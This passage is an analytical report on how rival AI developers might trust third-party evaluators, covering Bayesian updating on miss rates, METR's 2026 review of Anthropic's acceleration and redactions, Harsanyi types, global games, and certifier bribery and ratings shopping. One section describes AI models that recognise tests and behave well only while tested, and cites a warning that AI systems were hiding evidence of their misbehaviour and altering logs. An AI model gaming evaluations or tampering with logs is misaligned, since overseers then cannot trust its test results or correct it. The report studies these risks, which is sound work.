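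### Learning the truth about some cases

A and B could settle their dispute if they learned, from a source other than the evaluator, which audited companies had been racing. A whistleblower or an investigation after an accident might reveal this. A proficiency test with planted faults would also supply cases where the right answer is known independently of the evaluator.

Suppose 40 such cases come to light. A expects the evaluator to have passed 12 of them (30%), and B expects 20 (50%). If the evaluator passed 20, that result is about 33 times as likely on B's view as on A's, and A's confidence in its own view falls from 90% to about 22%. A then gives a certified developer a 0.70 chance of being restrained and B gives it 0.64, so neither relies on the certificate. If the evaluator passed 12, the result is about 27 times as likely on A's view as on B's. A's estimate rises to 0.91 and B's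 to 0.85, so both rely on the certificate. In either case they now act alike, although their estimates still differ.

Eight cases would shift the odds much less, by only a factor of two if the evaluator had passed four of them. Such evidence is also scarce because successful deceptions go unrecorded.

The cases that come to light may also be unrepresentative. Suppose A is right, and the evaluator passed 30 of 100 racing developers and failed 70. A company with a certificate has more freedom to take risks, so it is more likely to have a visible accident. If 40% of those that passed and 20% of those that failed are exposed, the public hears of 12 that passed and 14 that failed. The evaluator's apparent miss rate is then 46%, close to B's figure, although the true rate is 30%. A and B therefore have to agree about how accidents come to light to interpret them correctly.

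Planted faults avoid this bias because the testers choose the cases. Readers still have to judge whether a planted fault is as hard to find as one that a company has spent months concealing, but they can examine the planted material, so their disagreement is much narrower.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. Its reviews show both how parties can come to agree about a record and what prevents them from agreeing. Two of the reviews, and a separate assessment in November, concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This is separate from the company's safety disposition, but rivals would need to know it during an agreed slowdown.

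A disagreement between Anthropic and METR fits the theory closely. Anthropic's February report cited a survey of how its models were used. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The two disagreed about how much the answers revealed, though nobody disputed what the respondents had answered. METR's reviews are not always critical. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and found most of the evidence clearly represented.

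The dispute over the August report is harder to interpret. Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point at which AI would let it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company wrote in August that it did not believe its models had reached this point, and invited METR to examine the claim. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors.) Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the report did acknowledge some acceleration.

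METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure might be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

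These figures alone don't show that METR and Anthropic read the same evidence differently. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, while METR was estimating the pace in October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with an earlier model, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. But METR also reviewed the August report separately, comparing the public version with a private one and with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. So the difference comes partly from new data and partly from how Anthropic presented the older data.

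The views of people who saw the detailed evidence moved closer together. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This supports the idea that opinions merge, at least among people who can question one another and request more data. METR's finding is also more credible because the team had not expected it.

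In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Researchers on both sides remained unsure how to interpret the data as a whole.

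Outside readers were in a much worse position because Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI but, as Rodriguez explains, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

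A rival's conclusion therefore depends largely on what it already thought of METR. Suppose two rivals both start from even odds that there was a doubling, and METR then reports one. The first believes METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if there had been one and 10% of the time if there had not, so it now gives the doubling an 89% chance. The second thinks METR is prone to alarm and puts those figures at 90% and 60%, so it gives the doubling only a 60% chance. The second rival could use the full report to check whether the evidence was as strong as METR thought, but with the redacted report it can do little except weigh METR's conclusion by its opinion of METR.

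Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, the details that would let rivals agree about the evaluator would also help them speed up their own AI development.

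Outsiders may be able to check some of the evidence later. METR's chart of test scores included three internal models that were better than any public one. If Anthropic releases those models, outsiders can run their own tests and see whether the scores were accurate. To check METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration was due to AI, somebody else would have to see the redacted pages, which Mowshowitz suggests Congress should demand.

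### When the system under test can recognise the test

All these calculations assume that an evaluator's error rates stay the same from one audit to the next. In the model Acemoglu and colleagues use, the order of the signals doesn't matter, so an audit from five years ago is as informative as one from last week. They contrast this with work by the economist Mordecai Kurz, in which people agree about long-run frequencies but their beliefs don't merge because the world keeps changing.

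AI models can change an evaluator's error rates by recognising that they are being tested. Suppose a test catches 90% of the badly behaved models that don't recognise it, and that models that do recognise it behave well until it ends. If 10% of badly behaved models recognise the test, it catches 81% of them. If 60% of badly behaved models in the next generation recognise it, it catches 36%. The evaluator's miss rate has risen from 19% to 64%, although its staff and methods are the same. Developers who had all accepted the 19% figure would now have to guess the new rate, and their guesses could easily differ.

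More testing of the same kind wouldn't help them agree. A well-behaved model and a badly behaved one that always recognises tests would both get perfect scores, so even a hundred perfect scores wouldn't change the odds of which one is being tested. Planted faults are also less useful here. Testers can train a model to misbehave and see whether the evaluator notices, but unless they also train it to hide this during tests, it will be easier to catch than a model that does.

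The 2006 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues gives a more general reason to doubt what signals mean, which is that others may be trying to manipulate one's beliefs. A developer that learns which records auditors examine can prepare those records, just as a model can behave well in situations that look like tests. In both cases, a long public track record can make the evaluator less reliable by showing the developer or model what to expect.

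An evaluator could compare a model's conduct in tests with logs of its ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. This works only if the logs are complete. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools used to monitor them as critical to security. If a model can alter its own logs, the logs may match its test results even when its conduct in ordinary use did not.

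## Treating each party's misjudgement as private information

If developers can keep disagreeing about an evaluator no matter how long its record grows, a theory of audits has to include that disagreement. One way is to treat each developer's opinion of the evaluator as private information, like its costs, and work out what developers would do when none can see the others' opinions.

### What a developer knows about its own misjudgement

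Suppose A puts an evaluator's miss rate at 30% when the true rate is 25%. A doesn't know that its misjudgement is five points, because if it did, it would lower its estimate to 25%. A may know that its figure could easily be ten points out, but not in which direction. A model should therefore treat A's estimate, which A knows and B does not, as A's private information, rather than the error.

The effect of a misjudgement depends on who is misjudged. If A is too suspicious of B's disposition, perhaps because of an old broken promise, it can still hold back from racing against C. But A may race against all its rivals if it is too suspicious of an evaluator they share, because it then discounts every certificate the evaluator issues.

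A developer also has a belief about how well it judges others. Suppose A starts from even odds that B is restrained, and A's analysts then study B and conclude that it is. The analysts pass 90% of restrained companies. If A believes they pass only 10% of racing companies, it is 90% sure that B is restrained. If they really pass 40%, A should be only 69% sure, which is below the earlier threshold of 0.75. A then holds back because it overrates its analysts, and publishing the outside evaluator's error rate would not correct the mistake. Heath's objection concerned this kind of skill, because he was writing about players who judge each other directly. Where developers share an evaluator, their estimates of its miss rate, q, matter more.

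### Harsanyi's types

Private estimates lead to the same regress of beliefs about beliefs as Heath's objection. The regress seemed to make games with private information impossible to analyse until *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) showed how to avoid it. Harsanyi's example was two firms that compete on price, where neither firm knows its rival's costs or how much its rival knows about the firm's own costs.

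Harsanyi imagines a lottery that draws each player's type, the list of everything it privately knows or believes. All players know the lottery's probabilities, but each sees only its own type. A developer's type could be written as

t = (d, q̂, s, b),

where d is its disposition (restrained or racing), q̂ its estimate of the evaluator's miss rate, s its estimate of its own skill, and b the probabilities it gives to its rival's possible types. A fuller list would include its technical capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states that race to build a dangerous military technology, and compare cases where capabilities are unknown, private or public.

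Suppose developers A and B each either trust the evaluator or doubt it. The lottery makes both trusting 40% of the time, both doubtful 40%, only A trusting 10%, and only B trusting 10%. If A is trusting, the chance that B is too is 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%. A knows that a trusting B would put the chance that A is trusting at 80%, and a doubtful B would put it at 20%. A therefore expects B's estimate to be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Every further level of the regress follows from the same four probabilities, so nobody has to specify the levels one by one.

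Harsanyi handles facts that no player knows by averaging over them, using each player's own probabilities. The evaluator's true miss rate is such a fact, so A's estimate of it enters the game through A's expected payoffs, as a private cost would. A and B can permanently disagree about q without violating Harsanyi's assumption, provided they agree about how estimates are distributed among developers. Heath's condition requires much more agreement, because they would all have to know the evaluator's actual reliability.

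### How a spread of estimates can end restraint

In the running example, 80% of developers are still restrained, and two restrained developers still recognise each other 80% of the time (r = 0.8 and p = 0.8), but each developer now has its own estimate of q. The estimates are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.4, so their average is still 0.25.

By the earlier inequality, restraint pays for a developer whose estimate is below rp/(1 + r). If all restrained developers hold back, this limit is 0.64 / 1.8 = 0.356. But those with estimates between 0.356 and 0.4 will not hold back. They make up 15% of restrained developers, so the share of all developers that hold back is at most 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. The limit is then 0.545 / 1.68 = 0.324, and developers with estimates above that race too. Each departure lowers the limit for those who remain:

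| Restrained developers expected to hold back | Share of all developers | Highest estimate at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.356 |
| 85% | 0.68 | 0.324 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.299 |
| 66% | 0.53 | 0.278 |
| 59% | 0.47 | 0.257 |
| 52% | 0.42 | 0.236 |
| 45% | 0.36 | 0.213 |
| 38% | 0.30 | 0.186 |
| 29% | 0.23 | 0.149 |
| 16% | 0.13 | 0.092 |

The last limit is below 0.1, the lowest estimate anyone holds, so even the most trusting developer races, because it expects everyone else to. A developer with the correct estimate of 0.25 stops holding back at the sixth step. Developers could go through all these steps of reasoning before the first certificate appears.

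Now suppose the estimates run only from 0.2 to 0.3. The average is the same, but the highest estimate is below 0.356, so every restrained developer does better by holding back if the others do too. The process never starts, and full restraint is an equilibrium.

Everyone racing is also an equilibrium in both cases. If everyone else races, a developer that holds back gains no partners and loses whenever a racing rival passes as restrained, so it should race unless it thinks the evaluator never makes a mistake. With the narrow spread, restraint recovers if developers initially expect more than about 60% of restrained rivals to hold back, and collapses if they expect fewer.

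Restraint collapses abruptly as estimates spread out. If they are spread evenly around 0.25, everyone can hold back when the spread is 10.5 points on either side, but nobody can when it is 11. The shape of the spread also matters. Suppose half of restrained developers put q at 0.1 and the other half at 0.4. The half at 0.4 race, which lowers the limit to 0.32 / 1.4 = 0.229. This is still well above 0.1, so the other half can keep holding back. The average and extremes are the same as in the even spread that failed, but restraint survives because there are no developers with estimates in between who would drop out and drive out the rest.

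For simplicity, the calculation assumes that estimates never change, that a developer's own estimate tells it nothing about its rivals' estimates or dispositions, and that everyone knows r, p and how the estimates are spread. As in the first calculation of how much trust is needed for restraint, the evaluator passes restrained but distrustful developers only at rate q. If it passes them 90% of the time instead, the successive limits are 0.356, 0.281 and 0.085, so the wide spread ends restraint in three steps. The narrow spread still permits full restraint.

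Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, analyse a similar collapse among states. Almost every state in their model would prefer that nobody acquire new weapons, but only the state itself knows how inclined it is to arm. If each state thinks there is even a tiny chance that the other would arm no matter what, fear can build until an arms race is certain. Their remedy is cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. It allows an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely, provided that states committed to arming are rare enough. In the running example, one developer in five is racing, so it isn't clear that talk would work as well.

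### When estimates are nearly the same

Developers that read the same reports will often have similar estimates of the evaluator, so each can use its own estimate to guess the others'. Economists study this situation with global games, in which each player sees a slightly inaccurate private signal of the same fact. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) explain that such a game often has only one equilibrium if players are more inclined to act when others do.

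The standard example comes from the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. In a version about restraint, two players each get θ if both hold back, a player that holds back alone gets θ − 1, and a player that races gets 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, both holding back and both racing are equilibria. If each player instead sees θ with a tiny error, only one equilibrium remains. A player whose signal is at the point where it would switch between racing and holding back thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's signal is lower and that the other will race. Its expected payoff from holding back is then θ − 1/2, so players hold back only when their signal is above 1/2.

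Similar reasoning applies to the running example. Suppose all miss rates are equally likely beforehand, and every developer's estimate is very close to the truth. A developer at the limit expects half of its restrained rivals to have slightly higher estimates and race. The share that holds back is then 0.4, and restraint pays only if q is below 0.229. At the true rate of 0.25 everyone races, although their estimates are almost identical and all well below 0.356. (Below 0.229 universal racing is still an equilibrium too, because no estimate makes it worthwhile to hold back alone. In Carlsson and van Damme's game, a signal well above 1 does.)

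Restraint survived when estimates varied between 0.2 and 0.3 because everyone knew that nobody's estimate was above 0.3. The global game has no such bound, so the possible estimates rise past 0.356 over successive levels of belief, as they did when A's and B's estimates differed by at most two points. An agreed upper bound can therefore do more to preserve restraint than greater accuracy.

In a version that Morris and Shin studied, players also see a public signal. A good enough public signal can make everyone act, and a bad enough one can make everyone refrain, even if their private signals are far more informative about the fact. A single widely read test of an evaluator could likewise affect developers' behaviour more than the test's accuracy warrants.

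*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites two experimental studies as support for the equilibrium that global games select. But in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) list criticisms, including that the result depends on how precise private signals are relative to public ones, and that it isn't clear what the signals represent in practice. For developers, the signals could be impressions of an evaluator's staff and methods, though nobody has measured how precise those impressions are.

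### When hidden beliefs help cooperation

Lukyanov and Li (2025), in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, find that hidden beliefs can also make restraint easier, whereas the hidden estimates discussed so far only made it harder. In their game, an honest player always cooperates, while a strategic player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0. A strategic player gains b by defecting against a strategic partner who cooperates, but only b − m against an honest one. The penalty m could be guilt, legal action or a damaged reputation, and is large enough that nobody would want to defect against a partner known to be honest. A player who cooperates with a defector loses ℓ, an amount that only that player knows.

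Let π be the probability a player assigns to its partner being honest. Lukyanov and Li compare two cases. In one, both players have the same π and this is common knowledge. In the other, each player has its own π and knows only the distribution from which its partner's π is drawn. In both cases, a strategic player cooperates if ℓ is below a cutoff that depends on its π.

If ℓ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and b is at least 2, the cutoff with common beliefs is

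b/2 − √(b²/4 − (1 + m − b) × π/(1 − π))

until π reaches (b − 1)/m, and above that point everyone cooperates. With hidden beliefs, a strategic partner cooperates at the same average rate whatever one's own π, and the cutoff depends on that rate. Taking b = 3 and m = 4, and spreading π evenly between 0 and 1, their equations give these results:

| Chance given to the partner being honest | Strategic players who cooperate if beliefs are common knowledge | If beliefs are hidden |
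|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 35% | 42% | 0% |
| 45% | 72% | 100% |
| 50% or more | 100% | 100% |

Hidden beliefs reduce cooperation when π is below about 42% and raise it between there and 50%. A strategic player who puts π at 20% has little to gain by defecting if its partner is known to think the same, because a strategic partner will then cooperate only 18% of the time. If the partner's belief is hidden, the partner may be far more trusting. Strategic partners then cooperate 59% of the time on average, which makes defection more tempting. At 45%, hiding the partner's belief makes defection less tempting, because it lowers a strategic partner's cooperation rate from 72% to 59%.

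Lukyanov and Li give a more general explanation. When trust is low, the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma, and a partner's willingness to cooperate makes exploiting them more attractive. When π is above (b − 1)/m, it resembles a coordination game, and a partner's willingness to cooperate makes a player more willing to do the same. They also consider players who hold different beliefs and know what the other believes. If a sceptic faces a trusting partner, making the partner more trusting can make the sceptic cooperate less. Announcing that one developer has come to trust its rivals could therefore backfire if some of those rivals are looking for someone to exploit.

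The range in which hidden beliefs help can be very small. If m is 20 instead of 4, it runs only from about 9.5% to 10%. The running example has no such range. In that example, restraint is worthwhile up to an estimate of 0.356 if all restrained rivals hold back, and uncertainty about their estimates can only lower that limit. A developer gains more from cooperating with one more restrained rival than from exploiting it, because p is larger than q. Developers would be closer to Lukyanov and Li's strategic players if the evaluator were so weak that a racing company could exploit any rival willing to trust.

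### Disagreement about altruism

Lukyanov and Li still assume that players know the distribution of one another's beliefs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) drops the common prior from a related model. Each player's altruism, α, is the weight they give the other's payoff relative to their own. Each player knows only their own α, and the two may hold different and mistaken beliefs about each other's.

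What matters to a player is the chance, h, that the other will cooperate. Write T for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for the victim's payoff. The player should cooperate if α is at least

[(P − S) + hK] / [(T − P) − hK], where K = (T − R) − (P − S).

K compares temptation, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, with fear, the loss from being exploited. If temptation is greater, a player who expects cooperation needs more altruism to resist exploiting it, and under a common prior there is only one symmetric equilibrium. If fear is greater, a player who expects cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate. Hashidate gives an example with R = 1, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 2, where altruism, α, is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. A player needs an α of 1 to cooperate if they expect defection, but only 1/3 if they expect cooperation. In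 equilibrium, either everyone cooperates or nobody does, although the payoffs and the people are the same in both cases.

In the running example, temptation and fear are both 1/3, so K is 0. A developer that valued its rival's payoff at half its own would be indifferent between racing and holding back, whatever it expected its rival to do. If a developer instead fears a permanent disadvantage, so that being exploited leaves it with −1/3 rather than 0, it needs an α of 1 to be willing to hold back when it expects its rival to race, but only 1/3 when it expects restraint. Expectations about rivals therefore matter most when developers fear falling behind permanently.

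Hashidate also asks how confident players are in their beliefs. A player who distrusts their own best guess shifts it towards the worst case. In one example, the player needs at least a 50% chance that the partner is altruistic enough in order to cooperate, and their best guess is 64%. Moderate distrust lowers this to 57%, and stronger distrust lowers it to 36%, so the player stops cooperating. The calculation is approximate because it ignores how the partner would respond, but it suggests that two developers with the same estimate of q may act differently if one is less sure of it.

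Cooperation in Hashidate's model still depends on some shared knowledge. In equilibrium, players may disagree about how altruistic people are, but each correctly anticipates the cutoff that the other uses, which requires knowing roughly what the other believes. The result that everyone or nobody cooperates also assumes a common and correct prior, so shared beliefs about altruism are not enough to determine the outcome.

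### Who has to know the distribution

Heath could reply that private types only move his condition up a level. Developers no longer need common knowledge of the evaluator's reliability, but they do need common knowledge of how their estimates are distributed. Battigalli's (2023) lectures, *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, state that one informally assumes the game itself to be commonly known, or at least true and commonly believed. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes Harsanyi's players as if drawn from populations with "commonly-known proportions of types". The assumption matters, because if estimates range from 0.2 to 0.3 but all developers believe that they range from 0.1 to 0.4, everyone races.

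One answer is to include beliefs about the distribution in the types. Mertens and Zamir's *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* constructed a model that contains Harsanyi's infinite hierarchies of beliefs, and showed that games with a finite number of possible situations can approximate any such game. Then only the coherence of everyone's beliefs must be common knowledge. Players also need not share one set of probabilities. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that each type could count as a separate player with its own beliefs, which works even if no single lottery could have produced them all. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) extended the theory to players without a common distribution, though he advised using one unless there was a special reason not to.

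These constructions show that the theory does not logically require developers to agree on a distribution. They don't help an actual board, which could never list all the types such a model allows.

Developers can manage with common knowledge of much less than the full distribution. In the running example, it is enough that they have common knowledge that at least three-quarters of restrained developers put q below 0.3. Those developers make up at least 0.6 of the total, and if they hold back, restraint is the better choice for any restrained developer whose estimate is below 0.48 / 1.6 = 0.3. The remaining quarter can hold any estimate. Developers would still have to expect one another to act on this knowledge, because universal racing remains an equilibrium. But a statement about three-quarters of restrained developers is far easier to establish than a full distribution, and easier to agree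 on than the evaluator's exact miss rate.

### Whether types can explain anything at all

A model with enough types to cover every belief a developer might have may be compatible with almost any behaviour. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) prove a strong version of this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. An action is rationalizable if it remains after we repeatedly remove actions that are not a best choice under any remaining belief about what others will do. If two actions are both rationalizable for a player, then for each action there is a player with almost the same beliefs for whom only that action is rationalizable. The two players' beliefs, including their beliefs about others' beliefs, nearly match up to any chosen level and may differ substantially only above it.

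Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with two versions of Rubinstein's e-mail game. In both, each player gets 0.4 if both hold back, -0.6 for holding back alone, and 0 for racing, and each message has a 50% chance of getting lost. In the first version, the players initially think there is a 50% chance that holding back is a bad idea even if both do it. In the second, they initially think there is a 50% chance that holding back is worth so much that a player should do it even alone.

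A player who knows that the value is 0.4, has sent one message and has had no reply should put the chance that the other player received nothing at two-thirds. In the first version, a player who received nothing races, so this player races too. In the second version, a player who received nothing holds back, so this player also holds back, because doing so has an expected payoff of at least (2/3 × 0.4) − (1/3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07. The same reasoning applies to every later message. Even after twenty messages, the players race in the first version and hold back in the second, although their beliefs in the two versions match through many levels.

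For developers, the first version could begin with a rumour that the evaluator is useless, and the second with a rumour that the government is about to impose ruinous fines for racing. Even if both rumours were false and every developer knew it, a regulator who had checked ten levels of beliefs could not tell which outcome to expect. Relying on repeated dealings, as Heath prefers, would not help either. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz prove a similar result for repeated games: slightly different beliefs can make any feasible payoff the only predicted one, as long as it is no worse than what players could guarantee themselves.

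The theorem relies on a condition called richness, which requires that each action have some possible situation where it is best whatever the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this amounts to giving up all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. If everyone can read the law and see that it contains no fines for racing, the second rumour can't start. The result is also weaker when players move in turn. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) proves part of it for such games but gives counterexamples in which several outcomes remain possible despite small changes in beliefs.

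One could also object that both versions of the e-mail game begin with a 50% chance of a very different situation, so Kajii and Morris would not count them as close to a game where everyone knows the value from the start. By their stricter standard, some nearby game leads everyone to race, but none leads everyone to hold back. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that their own standard suits situations where there was no real earlier stage at which players had the same information. AI developers are in that situation, as the dispute over common priors showed.

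It also seems unlikely that boards reason through twenty levels. Weinstein and Yildiz think that people only partly work out their own beliefs. *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) extends Harsanyi's types to players who stop after a limited number of levels. But with the wide spread of estimates, restraint ended in ten steps, or three under the harsher assumption, so even a board that reasons through only a few levels might race.

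The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust any confident prediction that developers will hold back merely because they could. Some models of private estimates are still more plausible than others, so anyone who uses such a model to assess an audit regime has to specify which doubts developers might actually have and check whether the conclusion changes under different doubts.

### Measuring private estimates

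A regulator can't observe what a board believes about q, and the board may have no exact figure. Economists have proposed laboratory experiments to study such beliefs. Lukyanov and Li would pair participants with a computer that sometimes acts as an honest partner. They would tell some participants the probability of this and others only that there was some chance. Publishing the probability should increase cooperation where trust was low and reduce it where trust was high. Hashidate proposes to measure people's altruism, pay them for accurate beliefs about their partners, and ask how confident they are. If two people have the same altruism and beliefs, the more confident one should cooperate more often.

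These methods are harder to use on companies. Before a proficiency test, a regulator could ask each developer how many planted faults the evaluator will miss, and charge it more the further its answer is from the result. But a developer that wants its rivals to slow down gains if they think it trusts the evaluator, so it has a reason to give a low figure. A lead over its rivals might be worth billions, and the charge would have to be large by comparison to keep the developer honest.

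A regulator could learn more from what developers do. A company that relies on the evaluator's certificates when it buys another developer's model, or accepts liability for doing so, probably trusts the evaluator. In the running example, the regulator only needs to know whether three-quarters of restrained developers have estimates below 0.3, not each developer's exact estimate. But with only four or five frontier developers, one company's estimate can determine whether that condition holds, and the regulator must also judge which developers are restrained.

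## Evaluators who are paid, chosen or pressed by the developers they judge

An evaluator can change its own miss rate, which this report has so far treated as a fixed number that developers estimate well or badly. The evaluator decides how many people to assign to an audit, which leads to follow and what to publish, and these decisions depend on who pays it and who can refuse to work with it again. A rival that wants to estimate q therefore also has to estimate the evaluator's incentives, including any that come from arrangements the rival can't see.

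### How little a certifier may reveal

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that learns the quality of what a seller offers and then chooses what to tell buyers. In the markets Lizzeri considers, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

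Suppose goods are worth anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and only the seller knows a good's value. A certifier that reports exact values earns most by charging 1/4. Half of sellers then buy a report, so it earns an average of 1/8 per seller. Now suppose the certifier instead certifies everyone who pays and reveals nothing else. If buyers assume that an uncertified good is worthless, they pay 1/2, the average value, for a certified one. Every seller is then willing to pay up to 1/2 for the certificate, and the certifier earns four times as much. If some goods were harmful, the certifier would also have to exclude those.

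Such a certificate would be useless to rival developers, because it doesn't separate restrained companies from racing ones.

Buyers in this kind of model know the certifier's rule and know that the certifier follows it. When buyers don't know this, the certifier gains from appearing stricter than it is. In the example, buyers who think the certifier fails the worse half of goods would value a certified good at 0.75 instead of 0.50. The certifier's description of its own standard is therefore weak evidence, and two buyers can reasonably disagree about what a pass is worth.

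AI developers also differ from Lizzeri's sellers because they only partly understand their own systems. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models sellers with such partial knowledge. The certifier can get sellers to reveal what they already know, and it can collect new data about quality. It profits most by getting sellers to reveal as much as possible while restricting the new data it collects. A profit-seeking AI evaluator might likewise be good at extracting a company's existing test results but run too few new tests of its own.

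Even a weak certifier can do some good. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models sellers who choose how good to make their products. They choose higher quality with a certifier than without one, though lower than if buyers could see quality for themselves.

### What honesty has to be worth

Lizzeri's certifier may reveal little, but it doesn't lie. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) examines when a certifier would refuse a bribe. In each round, a new producer arrives with a good worth between 0 and 1. The certifier can inspect the good and report its value honestly for a fee, or take a bribe to certify it at the highest value without inspection. Buyers learn the true value after using the good, and if they catch the certifier lying, they never trust it again.

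Write f for the fee, c for the cost of an inspection, and δ for how much each round counts relative to the one before. A bribe may come as favours instead of cash, so let λ be the fraction of it that the certifier can actually use. The most tempting bribe is 1 − f, and the certifier stays honest if

λ(1 − f) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2f)(f − c).

The left side is what the certifier gains from the bribe, and the right side is the future income it would lose. Suppose that inspections cost nothing, the certifier can use the whole bribe, and the fee is 1/4. The bribe is worth 0.75 and honest work brings in 0.125 per round on average, so the certifier's future income must be worth at least six rounds of honest work, which means δ must be at least 0.86. With a fee of 0.10, its future income must be worth more than eleven rounds.

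A low fee makes corruption more tempting. Strausz finds that honesty sometimes requires a fee higher than the one that would maximise an honest evaluator's profit, because raising the fee also reduces the largest bribe a producer will pay.

Competition similarly weakens the incentive to be honest. If two certifiers share the work equally, each has half as much future income to lose, and the six rounds become twelve. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, so a regulator may have to choose between a single evaluator that has little reason to be informative and several that are more tempted to be dishonest.

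Strausz applies the argument to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated accounting from consulting in the United States after Enron's auditor, Andersen, had certified its false accounts. He suggests that the separation may have made corruption more likely by reducing an honest auditor's expected income. But Andersen had allegedly received lucrative consulting work in return for favourable audits, and the Act also blocks that kind of bribe. If the Act halved the value of a bribe and reduced honest income by 30%, the requirement would fall from six rounds to 4.3, making corruption less likely overall.

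Vague certificates can also help keep certifiers honest. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that less precise disclosure limits the bribes that producers are willing to offer. A vague certificate may therefore come from an honest evaluator or a compromised one. Respectable certifiers issue them too. *Coarse Grades* notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which certifies products, typically keep exact test results confidential.

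The buyers in Strausz's model know that bribery is possible, but they can't see it happen. They can see the fee, and Strausz points out that they don't need to know the certifier's costs or patience if the fee is in a range that would keep any plausible certifier honest. This resembles the earlier result that developers can rely on an agreed upper bound for q without agreeing on its value. If certifiers compete and their fees are secret, buyers can't infer honesty from the fee. If only half of the buyers hear about a lie, or only half believe the report of it, the certifier loses half as much and again needs a future worth twelve rounds to stay honest.

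### Shopping for a verdict

A developer can get a misleading certificate without corrupting anybody. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed how in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), a study of credit ratings. In their model, each agency reports its honest opinion, but the company selling the asset sees several opinions and publishes the most favourable. Investors treat the published rating as unbiased. Agencies give nearly the same rating to a simple asset, so the company gains little by shopping around. They disagree more about complex assets, so the published ratings of these are inflated.

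In the running example, an evaluator passes 90% of restrained developers and 25% of racing ones. Suppose developers may consult several equally good evaluators whose mistakes are independent, and show their rivals only a pass:

| Evaluators consulted | Restrained developers with a pass to show | Racing developers with a pass to show | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 25% | 3.24 |
| 2 | 99% | 44% | 2.24 |
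| 3 | 99.9% | 58% | 1.73 |

A developer benefits from restraint only if p/q exceeds 2.25, so a second opinion is just enough to remove that benefit. If all evaluators made the same mistakes, shopping for an evaluator would not help a racing developer, and q would stay at 25%. Methods for judging AI developers are new and evaluators use different ones, so their verdicts probably vary a good deal.

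The damage depends on what rivals know about the developer's search for an evaluator. A rival that sees a pass and assumes it was the only verdict estimates a 94% chance that the developer is restrained. If the rival learns that a second evaluator failed the developer, its estimate falls to 66%, lower than the 80% it would have assumed without any audit. Developers could prevent this confusion by announcing every audit before it starts, so that rivals would notice a missing report.

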